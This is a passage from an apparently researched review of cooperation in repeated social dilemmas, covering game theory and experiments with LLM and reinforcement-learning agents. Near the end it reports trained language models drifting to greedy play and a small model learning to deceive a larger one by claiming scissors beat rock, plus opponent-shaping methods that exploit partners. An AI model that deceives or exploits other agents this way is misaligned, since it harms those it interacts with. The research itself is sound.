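At ε = 0.1, this takes 2,999 remaining rounds. Even at ε = 0.5 it takes 23, more than twice the length of the standard game. For the two-player game with m = 0.75, the same calculation gives v ≥ 2/ε − 0.5, or 20 rounds at ε = 0.1. These are worst-case guarantees, so cooperation may well be possible in much shorter games. But they show why a reputation is harder to maintain in a group. A single selfish member can end cooperation for everyone, and the chance that all the others are committed shrinks quickly as the group grows.

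Fudenberg and Maskin's result is also a warning against explaining too much by reputation. By choosing a suitable type of crazy player, a theorist can make any outcome that gives every player more than the stage-game equilibrium into an equilibrium of a long finite game, however small the probability ε of that type. Fudenberg and Maskin hoped that economists could still judge between equilibria by asking which types were plausible. Benoît and Krishna later weakened this hope by showing that a single type, a player who is indifferent between all outcomes, can support all of these equilibria. In their proof, this type needs to appear only near the end of the game, so they suggest that "senility" may be a better word than irrationality.

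### Too little memory to count the rounds

Backward induction also assumes that players can follow any strategy, however complicated. Abraham Neyman dropped this assumption in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players are finite automata, a simple model of a computer. An automaton is in one of a fixed number of states. Each state determines an action, and the other players' moves determine which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

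An automaton needs far more states to defect for the first time in the last round. Suppose the other three players in the standard game contribute in every round. To contribute nine times and then withhold in round ten, the automaton needs ten states, one for each round. With fewer, it would return by round ten to a state in which it had contributed, and it would contribute again.

An automaton with nine states that stops contributing must do so by round nine. If it stops in round nine and the others stop in round ten, it earns 8 × 32 + 44 + 20 = 320 tokens, the same as if it had contributed in every round. So if no player has more than nine states, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four to contribute until one of them stops, and contributions continue through round ten.

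Neyman's theorem for two players covers much larger automata. In a long enough game of T rounds, players with anywhere between the square root of T and T squared states have an equilibrium with payoffs within half a point of mutual cooperation. In still longer games, the range of states can be wider and the payoffs even closer to full cooperation. Many of these automata have more than enough states to count to T, but cooperation can survive because the equilibrium may use up those states, for instance by requiring a long, irregular sequence of moves. A player who used states for counting would then make mistakes in the sequence and set off a punishment.

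Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that a player with unlimited memory can cooperate to the end with a partner whose memory is limited. The partner's number of states can grow with the length of the game, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. When both players have exponentially many states, they defect throughout, as originally predicted.

Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation did well in Robert Axelrod's simulation because Axelrod included only a limited set of strategies. With those strategies, the game had a range of cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection.

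This mechanism is a poor fit for learned agents that are given the round number, because Neyman's automata have to use states to count rounds. It is a much better fit for a policy with neither a round counter nor a long memory.

### Players who accept slightly less than the best payoff

In 1980 Roy Radner relaxed the assumption that players always take the best option available. In his approximate equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by more than a small amount by switching strategies. In the ten-round game, a player who withholds only in round ten gains 12 tokens, an average of 1.2 a round. In a hundred-round game, withholding only in the last round gains the same 12 tokens, an average of 0.12 a round. Players who don't care about differences of this size can contribute in every round, including the last.

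Benoît and Krishna discuss an objection to averaging, which is that a tiny loss per round can add up to a large total in a very long game. One could instead limit the total loss, but even a small total can be large compared with what is left to earn near the end. For example, a player who contributes in round ten gives up 12 tokens when only 44 are available.

A surprisingly small tolerance can still support a lot of cooperation. Suppose four players plan these contributions over ten rounds and all stop if anybody lapses:

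20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1

Contributing 1 token in round ten costs a player 0.6 tokens, so withholding it gains 0.6. Withholding the 2 tokens due in round nine saves 1.2 but forfeits the 0.6 that the player would have earned from everyone's contribution in round ten, for a net gain of 0.6. The net gain is the same in rounds six, seven and eight, and in the first five rounds withholding leaves the player worse off. Players who ignore a gain of 0.6 tokens over the whole game can therefore follow the plan and earn 278.6 tokens each, compared with 200 if nobody contributed. Benoît and Krishna credit Chou and Geanakoplos with the general theorem that a willingness to ignore any positive gain, however small, is enough to sustain cooperation if players can contribute any amount and the game is long enough.

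These contributions decline towards the end, much as people's do, although the players are almost perfectly selfish and know exactly when the game ends. Contributions would also decline among conditional cooperators who match the others imperfectly, so the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The theory also doesn't imply that nearly selfish players will follow this plan, because contributing nothing remains an equilibrium.

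A reinforcement-learning policy might act as if it had such a tolerance even if no one designed it to. Withholding only in round ten raises a player's total earnings by less than 4 percent, and training may be slow to pick up a gain that small if earnings vary much more from game to game. The gain should be easier to learn if the training algorithm can credit it to the move in round ten.

### Valuing fairness or the norm itself

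A player who values more than their own tokens may contribute in the last round, even though no later rounds remain to influence. In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty (2023) models three such motives as terms added to a player's own payoff. They apply to the standard public goods game as follows.

An altruist values a token received by another player at some fraction of a token of their own. Contributing one token lowers their own payoff by 0.6 tokens and raises the combined payoff of the other three members by 1.2, so an altruist contributes if that fraction is above one half. A player with a sense of duty gets a fixed satisfaction from contributing, whatever the others do, and contributes all 20 tokens if that satisfaction is worth more than the 12 tokens they lose by doing so.

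An efficiency-seeker gets the satisfaction only if everybody cooperates. If that satisfaction is worth more than 12 tokens, the player contributes when they expect the others to and withholds otherwise. A single round among efficiency-seekers then has two equilibria, one where everybody contributes and one where nobody does. This meets the condition of Benoit and Krishna's theorem, so the players can reward nine rounds of contributions with a tenth in which everybody contributes. A contribution norm sustained by shared expectations works in much the same way.

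To tell these motives apart, Chakraborty had 90 students at the University of British Columbia play five-round prisoner's dilemmas with shrinking payoffs. In some sessions each round paid three quarters as much as the round before, and in others one quarter. The gain from defecting on a cooperator started at 600 points and fell by round five to about 190 in the three-quarters sessions and about 2 in the one-quarter sessions.

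Students cooperated more in the last round when payoffs shrank faster. Purely selfish players would never cooperate in the last round. Altruists would have no reason to cooperate more, because the cost to them and the benefit to their partner shrink together, whereas a fixed satisfaction from duty or mutual cooperation matters more as the stakes fall. But most students responded to what their partner had just done, which doesn't fit a sense of duty. Chakraborty estimated that 40 to 49 percent of players were selfish, 36 to 45 percent were efficiency-seekers, 6 to 20 percent were altruists, and very few were motivated by duty.

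However, the stakes in the last round were tiny. At 300 points to the Canadian dollar, cooperating with a cooperative partner in the faster version cost less than one cent. Many people evidently like mutual cooperation when it is almost free, but this result doesn't show how much they would pay for it.

Preferences can also explain too much, because a theorist can account for any contribution by assuming that the player gets enough satisfaction from making it. This explanation is much easier to test if the same preferences must also predict behaviour in other games, especially single-round games, where players gain nothing from a reputation.

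### Testing the reputation account in people

Andreoni and Miller (1993) made this comparison in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a direct test of the 1982 model. One group played 200 single-round games and could not build reputations. According to Chakraborty, they also varied the probability that a participant's opponent was a computer using tit-for-tat.

The reputation model predicted behaviour in the repeated games well. As it implies, participants cooperated more when they thought they were more likely to be playing a tit-for-tat computer. But the group without reputations also cooperated, and did so just as much after 200 rounds. Confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain this after so much practice. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are "altruistic types".

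Selfish players who suspect their partner may be cooperative are therefore often right. This supports the reputation account, because they would otherwise lose that suspicion with experience. It also means that cooperation in a repeated game comes from both selfish players protecting a reputation and players who want to cooperate anyway.

Cox, Pflum and Healy tried to remove reputation from a repeated game. Participants first played five finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved before the other. In a second set of games, the experimenters revealed players' earlier choices, so that a selfish player could no longer pass for a reciprocator. Cooperation persisted, although a model with only selfish reputation-builders predicts that it will unravel completely.

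A population of identical selfish policies would contain no agents that always reciprocate. Some agents might imitate reciprocators for a time, but over many training games the others would learn that every partner defects near the end. A reputation for reciprocating should then lose its value, and defection should spread to earlier rounds. If the training population includes some agents that always reciprocate, selfish policies have a lasting reason to imitate them.

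### Predictions for learned agents

The mechanisms lead to different predictions for a learned agent that plays the standard game with a known last round.

| Mechanism | Last round | Earlier rounds | Change that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several equilibria | Nothing in the plain game; full contributions if a suitable coordination round follows | The same | Adding or removing the coordination round |
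| Reputation | Selfish agents withhold | Contributions until a final stretch that doesn't grow with the length of the game | Revealing that the other players are selfish |
| Too little memory | No special drop | Responses to the others' moves, whatever the round number | Giving the agent a round counter |
| Tolerance for small losses | Small contributions, or full ones if the tolerance is large | Larger contributions the further away the end is | Making contributions more costly by lowering m |
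| Fairness or norms | Contributions, sometimes only if the others are expected to contribute | Contributions on the same terms | Multiplying all the token payoffs |

The most useful comparison is between round ten and a single-round game with the same payoffs. An agent that contributes for nine rounds but withholds in the tenth and in single-round games behaves like a selfish player with a reputation to protect. If an agent contributes in single-round games too, a preference or a trained habit is a better explanation. Multiplying every payoff by ten can help identify which preference, because a fixed satisfaction from cooperating should have less effect at higher payoffs, while altruism should have the same effect.

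Changing the length of the game can distinguish the reputation account from simple decay. If an agent starts withholding in round eight of a ten-round game, the reputation account predicts that it will keep contributing well past round eight in a fifty-round game. If its contributions decay from the start, it would start withholding at about round eight in the longer game too.

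## The view that agents follow trained habits, not the horizon

A language model that contributes in all ten rounds may be repeating a response it learned in training for this kind of game, rather than protecting a reputation or caring about fairness. If so, the number of rounds left should have little effect on its contributions, while rewording the instructions without changing the rules may have a large effect. A model acting from habit can also keep contributing when this helps nobody, which distinguishes habit from a preference for fairness or mutual cooperation.

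### The horizon test on Qwen 2.5

Teo tested 360 combinations of model size (from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), temperature (how random the output is, at five levels), compression (two degrees), tuning (tuned or untuned) and description of the game (neutral, cooperative or competitive). In each combination, 24 groups of four copies of the model played the game, to match the 96 people in St. Gallen.

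No combination reproduced the human decline. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3B model with the competitive description, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round. Tuned models given the neutral description still contributed between 8.0 tokens (the 32B model) and 15.6 tokens (the 7B model) in round ten.

To find out whether the models used the horizon, Teo compared the ten-round prompt with one in which the game continued after each round with probability 0.8. The tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the indefinite game, depending on the temperature. The folk theorem allows for cooperation in that game, because 0.8 is well above the threshold of one half. Longer play can't explain the difference, since the indefinite game lasts only five rounds on average. Smaller models, and untuned models of every size, gave about the same in both games.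 Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, also found that language models cooperate more when they may meet their partner again, but apply such rules more rigidly than people do.

Teo then told the 32B model that it was playing the final round. A selfish player would have contributed nothing. The model gave its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise because it did not recur. Teo interprets this to mean that the model has learned to associate cooperation with games that have no fixed end, but does not reason backwards from a particular last round.

 

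Steady contributions can't show whether the model can reason backwards, because withholding in the last round takes no backward induction. They also don't show that the model is following a habit, since a player who values fairness would contribute too. One way to tell a habit from a taste for fairness is to lower m below 0.25, so that each contributed token reduces the group's total payoff, but Teo kept m at 0.4 throughout.

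As printed, the prompt also gives conflicting information about whether the game is ending. It describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final round. Because it asks for only a number, the model has no room to reason in writing.

### The level-k account

Teo calls the models "static level-k players". Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take about others. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. The usual illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player guesses 22.2. Guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 as the level rises, but people average about 37.

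In Teo's account, training gives a model a level for each category of game, and larger models get higher levels. The model then keeps this level in every round instead of revising its beliefs about the other players.

The guessing game supports this only weakly. At three of the five temperatures, guesses fell with each increase in model size among four of the six models, an order that chance would produce one time in 24. The other two models don't fit this pattern. The 3B model guessed about 0.9 in its four-bit version and about 44.5 in its eight-bit version, and the 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it can't be reached by starting from 50 and repeatedly taking two-thirds.

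The account has a bigger problem in the public goods game, where withholding is always the best reply. A selfish player at level 1 or higher contributes nothing, so no level above 0 predicts a steady 8 or 15 tokens. Teo instead measures depth by how strongly a model's contribution responds to a stated average contribution of the other players. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5B model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, the 7B model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32B model 0.47 to 0.70, which is close to human conditional cooperators. The response clearly increases with model size, but it measures reciprocity rather than steps of reasoning.

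A model can also respond to the other players and still make flat contributions. Suppose a model gives 3.6 tokens when the others give nothing, and 0.55 more for each token they give on average. Four copies that start at 8 tokens will stay at 8, because 3.6 + 0.55 × 8 = 8, even if each copy updates its beliefs perfectly. The Zurich students' average rule settles at about 1.7 tokens, which is why their contributions fall. Teo has good evidence that these models respond in a stable way, but much less evidence that the response is a level of reasoning.

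### A remembered ending

Bin Tareaf had twelve open-weight models play five games with published human results. Eleven completed the public goods game. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, over 30 runs per model.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 |
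| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 |
| Phi-3 mini | 53 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 |

The eight round-one matches with human contributions are weak evidence, because half the endowment is an obvious round number as well as the usual human average. Three Qwen3 models seem to follow pure habit, since their average contributions were exactly the same at the start and the end. But Gemma and Llama nearly doubled their contributions, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed level. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell, and it started so low that it resembles a selfish player more than a typical human one.

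In the most telling test, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned a player more whatever the partner did, which left no reason to defect in any round. Three of ten models still defected in the last round. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but did so in 32 percent of final rounds. A model that had misread the payoffs would probably have defected earlier as well. A better explanation is that the models followed a remembered pattern in which players of this game defect at the end.

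A sudden drop in round ten is therefore weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it would be in people, unless the same model keeps cooperating when defection doesn't pay. The result also counts against the simplest version of the habit view, because Qwen3-32B responded to the last round, even though it did so in a game where defection doesn't pay.

A model may follow a trained habit without recognising the experiment. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they could name each game, and their answers did not predict how they played.

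### Changes that should not matter

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, without changing the wording or payoffs. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. The order of the list gives neither a selfish player nor a fair-minded one a reason to choose differently.

Effects this large were rare, though. Across the games that allowed a proper test, changing only the presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content had one in 56 of 111. The effects of content changes are much weaker evidence of habit. For example, giving the agent a self-interested character ended cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, but a person who had agreed to play a selfish character would defect too.

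*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reported more cooperation when every payoff was multiplied by a constant, which neither selfishness, altruism nor a fixed satisfaction from cooperating predicts. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) varied the endowment and the multiplier in a public goods game and found that Llama 3.3 70B kept contributing a lot and o1-mini kept contributing very little. A selfish player would also contribute little at every setting, so only Llama's behaviour looks like a habit.

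### Larger models with room to reason

One objection is that these experiments tested small models and gave them little chance to reason. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional deliberation mode, which may have mattered a great deal. When Qwen3-8B was prompted to reason step by step, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 100 percent to about 1 percent.

Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game gives similar evidence. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the other rejects. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants points should reject any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill, a 7B model and the only one of the twelve with reasoning training, did this reliably. The others mostly did not follow the payoffs. Qwen3-32B, for example, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly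 the cutoff people use in the original game. The evidence on reasoning models is limited, since it comes from one small model.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues ran a similar control on much more capable models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner, either in a prisoner's dilemma or in a "harmony game", where cooperating always earns more. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60 percent of harmony rounds, often because they tried to match their partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every harmony round.

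GPT-5.2 is the most informative of these because it always defected against generous partners in the last round of the dilemma. It did not do so in the harmony game, so its last-round defection depended on the payoffs and was not automatic. The harmony test was small, with one game per model in each of 18 conditions. It also cannot show that deliberation made the difference, because the newer models were trained differently too, and they still beat the older ones when de Melo and colleagues reduced their thinking.

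Teo accepts that larger models may be able to reason back from the last round, and cites Affonso (2026), who found in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that some frontier models cooperate until round nine and defect in round ten. But commercial models still have habits. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that four of five commercial models paid to avert a disaster that could not happen, although three of the four paid far less when told in the prompt that only their own payoff mattered.

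In Teo's experiment, the neutral prompt doesn't give the model a goal, so contributing isn't necessarily a mistake. The competitive prompt tells the model to maximise its own earnings, but contributions still almost never declined.

### Following a trend in the history

A subtler version of the habit view is that capable models respond to earlier rounds, but only by continuing the pattern. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5. In each of six rounds, 50 agents saw the cost of joining a public project and decided whether to join. Joining paid more when more of the others joined, so each agent had to predict their choices. In equilibrium, the decision depends on the current cost, not the order of earlier costs.

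When costs rose steadily and the agents' payoffs depended only weakly on each other, showing them the last three rounds cut the average error from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When costs jumped up and down and payoffs depended strongly on each other, the same history cut the error only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extrapolating a trend.

The evidence for this is mixed. In another sequence of jumping costs, with weak dependence, seeing the history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3, although there was no steady trend to extrapolate. The errors also differed widely between sequences when agents saw no history, which trend-following can't explain. More fundamentally, the equilibrium assumes that every agent expects the others to play it. An agent that doubts this should learn from what the others did in earlier rounds, so using the history is compatible with good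 strategic reasoning.

### Identical copies

It is unfair to expect copies of one model to reproduce the full range of human contributions, because human groups mix free-riders with conditional cooperators and a group of four copies has only one type. Raising the temperature makes each copy noisier but doesn't turn it into a free-rider. When Teo pooled differently configured models in the guessing game, the relative spread of guesses rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

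This reply explains the missing decline less well. Four identical players who all used the average Zurich rule would still give less and less. Contributions from copies of a language model could fall in the same way, but they mostly don't, which is evidence about how the model itself responds to the other players.

### Habits as a design goal

Contributions that don't collapse in round ten may be useful to someone building cooperative agents, even if the agents don't understand why they contribute. If four copies each give 15.6 tokens in the last round, as the 7B model did on average, each earns about 29 tokens instead of the 20 that selfish players would get.

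But a useful habit has to persist in some situations and change in others. An agent that stops cooperating when someone reorders a list is unreliable, and one that contributes to preventing a disaster that cannot happen is wasteful. A designer would want agents to keep contributing near the end of the game but stop when their contributions no longer help anyone, and knowing when to stop requires some attention to the payoffs.

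### What a believer in strategic reasoning can accept

Someone who expects capable agents to reason strategically can accept nearly all the findings on small models, including the flat contributions, the effect of listing order and the scripted defections, because none of them shows what a model does when it has the ability and room to work through the game. The 32B model's higher contributions under an indefinite horizon fit the strategic view, but a learned association explains them equally well.

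Someone who holds this theory can't count every last-round defection as support for it. To support the theory, a model must defect at the end of a dilemma and cooperate at the end of a game where cooperation has the higher payoff, as GPT-5.2 did. A cleaner test would have one model play both games with and without deliberation. If the difference between the two endings appeared only with deliberation, reasoning during the game would be the likely cause, but if it appeared either way, the model would have learned to tell the games apart during training.

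## The view that the learning method decides the outcome

The same model can contribute or free-ride depending on how it was trained. Teo's tuned 7B version of Qwen 2.5 was only prompted to play the public goods game, not trained on it, and still contributed 15.6 of its 20 tokens in round ten. When other researchers trained that model on its own earnings in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect in every round. When they added one term to the training rule, it cooperated in almost every round.

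### Why independent learning tends towards defection

In independent learning, an algorithm trains each agent on its own reward and treats the other players as part of the environment. To see where this leads in the standard game, suppose a player contributes one more token and otherwise keeps to the same plan. If the other three respond by contributing R more tokens in total over the rest of the game, the player's earnings change by

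(m − 1) + m × R = −0.6 + 0.4R

The extra token benefits the player only if R is above 1.5. Early in training the policies are close to random, so what the others do hardly depends on what the player did, and R is therefore close to zero. This pushes all four players to contribute less, in every round at once. Once they all withhold, they have little chance to discover that contributing could lead others to contribute in return. In round ten, R is zero whatever policies the others have.

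Partners would have to respond strongly to change this. Suppose each of the other three always gives the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. One extra token then raises their combined contributions by one token in the next round, two thirds of a token in the round after, and so on, as long as nobody reaches the limit of 0 or 20. The total passes 1.5 after two rounds, so a selfish learner would learn to contribute up to round eight. If the others instead followed the average rule of the Zurich students, R could never exceed about 0.6, and a selfish learner would learn to free-ride from the start.

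This argument doesn't rely on backward induction, so independent learners should also defect in games with no last round. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, where they trained pairs of agents on an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Cooperation is an equilibrium of this game, but independent learners averaged −1.98 a round over 50 training runs.

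This tendency is strong but has exceptions. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 independent learners on a network where each played prisoner's dilemmas with its neighbours. Most of the densely connected random networks ended in complete mutual defection. In one kind of sparse network, where two agents were on average more than three links apart, mutual defection never rose above about 60 percent.

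### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

The first answer to this problem was LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a method from Foerster and colleagues. An independent learner estimates how its reward would change if it altered its own policy and its partner's policy stayed the same. A LOLA learner estimates its reward after the partner has also taken one learning step, and accounts for how its own policy affects the direction of that step.

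Let θ₁ be the numbers that define agent 1's policy and V₁ its expected total reward, with θ₂ and V₂ the same for agent 2. The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and δ and η are step sizes. The two updates are:

independent learner: change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁

LOLA learner: change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term is the product of two effects. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much agent 2's next learning step changes when agent 1 alters its policy, and ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's policy moves. For example, suppose agent 1 becomes a little more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated. This may lower agent 1's immediate reward, which the first term captures. But it also makes cooperation more rewarding for agent 2, so agent 2's next learning step will point more towards cooperation. Agent 1 gets more reward when agent 2 cooperates, so the extra term is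 positive.

Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for full cooperation. Their policies matched tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for independent learners. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with an independent one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA learner gained more. These methods, which researchers call opponent shaping, can be used to exploit a naive partner as well as to reach cooperation.

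LOLA also has a practical weakness, since its basic form needs access to the partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents collect coins and an agent loses points when its partner takes a coin of that agent's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent of the time when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves.

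LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA learners meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without being shaped in return.

### Language models drift towards greed

All these agents began with random policies, whereas a language model begins with cooperative habits from its earlier training. These habits could in principle supply the reciprocity that independent learning needs. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself in three two-player games of ten rounds, and the training algorithm rewarded each player only for its own points.

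The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt labelled the actions A and B and did not name the game, to keep the models from recognising it.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. The players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If their combined requests exceed what is available, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. Both do best over many rounds by leaving each item to whoever values it more, but in any single round a player gains by asking for everything.

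The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players must divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. Both hands become public before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above it and drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling to the greedy payoff, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. Training evidently reduced honesty less than sharing, probably because telling the truth didn't lower a player's payoff once both players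 took everything.

The habits that Teo and Bin Tareaf measured therefore offer weak protection once somebody trains a model on the game, and they also left larger models open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take a growing share of the coins. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. In a single run, the small model also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, again set to low effort, after about 150 steps.

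### The Advantage Alignment update

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method that needs less computation, from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

The method uses a quantity called the advantage, which is how much more an agent earns from a move onwards than it earns on average from that position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with a larger expression. For agent 1's move in round t, it is

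A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary training.
- A₂(t) is agent 2's advantage in this round, which is positive if agent 1's move helped agent 2.
- The bracket adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. At β = 0 the method is the same as independent learning.

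If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the bracketed term is positive and training favours moves that help agent 2. If the game has gone badly for agent 1, the term is negative and training favours moves that hurt agent 2.

Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. As an example with these values, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the total is −0.5 + 0.45 × 1 × 1.8 = +0.31, and training makes cooperation more likely. If that earlier advantage was −2, the total is −1.31, and training makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, such updates produce something close to tit-for-tat.

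The method multiplies agent 2's present advantage by agent 1's past advantages because the derivation assumes that agent 2 chooses actions more often the more total reward they lead to. Rewarding agent 2 now raises the value of its earlier actions, so it will take them more often in future games. Agent 1 should want that only if those actions were good for agent 1. Duque and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, LOLA's extra term also reduces to a product of the two agents' advantages.

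They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move a pair of agents away from it once they have fully settled there.

### Scores against cooperators, defectors and learners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with this method in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against an unconditional defector, they lost the first round and then mostly defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

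| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' points. They averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum of 50, but got only 17.5 with a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment gives up some of that joint payoff to protect against greedy partners. Its agents also took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, so "cooperative" is a better description of their play when the partner can retaliate.

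Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and trained new, purely selfish models against them in Trust-and-Split. The selfish models learned to cooperate, as one would expect if the frozen agents reward cooperation and punish greed. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

Other shaping methods can be much worse for the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to steer partners that were also learning. In one of their repeated two-player games, the shaping agent averaged 2.98 points and held its partner to 1.01.

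Piche and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered, with three runs for each version. One part was a store of older copies of the agent, which served as partners in half of the training games. Another was estimating advantages by comparing games with the same random draws. The table shows average points when agents played copies of themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
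|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without matched random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was necessary in all three games. Without it, the models defected in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, even though they still trained against older copies of themselves. Of the other two parts, training against older copies mattered only in Split No-Comm, and matched draws mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the scores noisier.

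The method is not yet reliable. In both splitting games, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy payoff, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the failing runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text began to differ from those the training software calculated, and the model's output then degenerated. That looks more like an engineering fault than a flaw in the theory. But when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down.

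The strength β also needs tuning. If it is too high, agents can increase the alignment term by making their own advantages negative, since two negative numbers have a positive product. During training, each agent's update also uses the other's rewards, which competing developers may not want to share, although they aren't needed after training.

### Cooperation from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without any special term in the training rule. The agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of a game. They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

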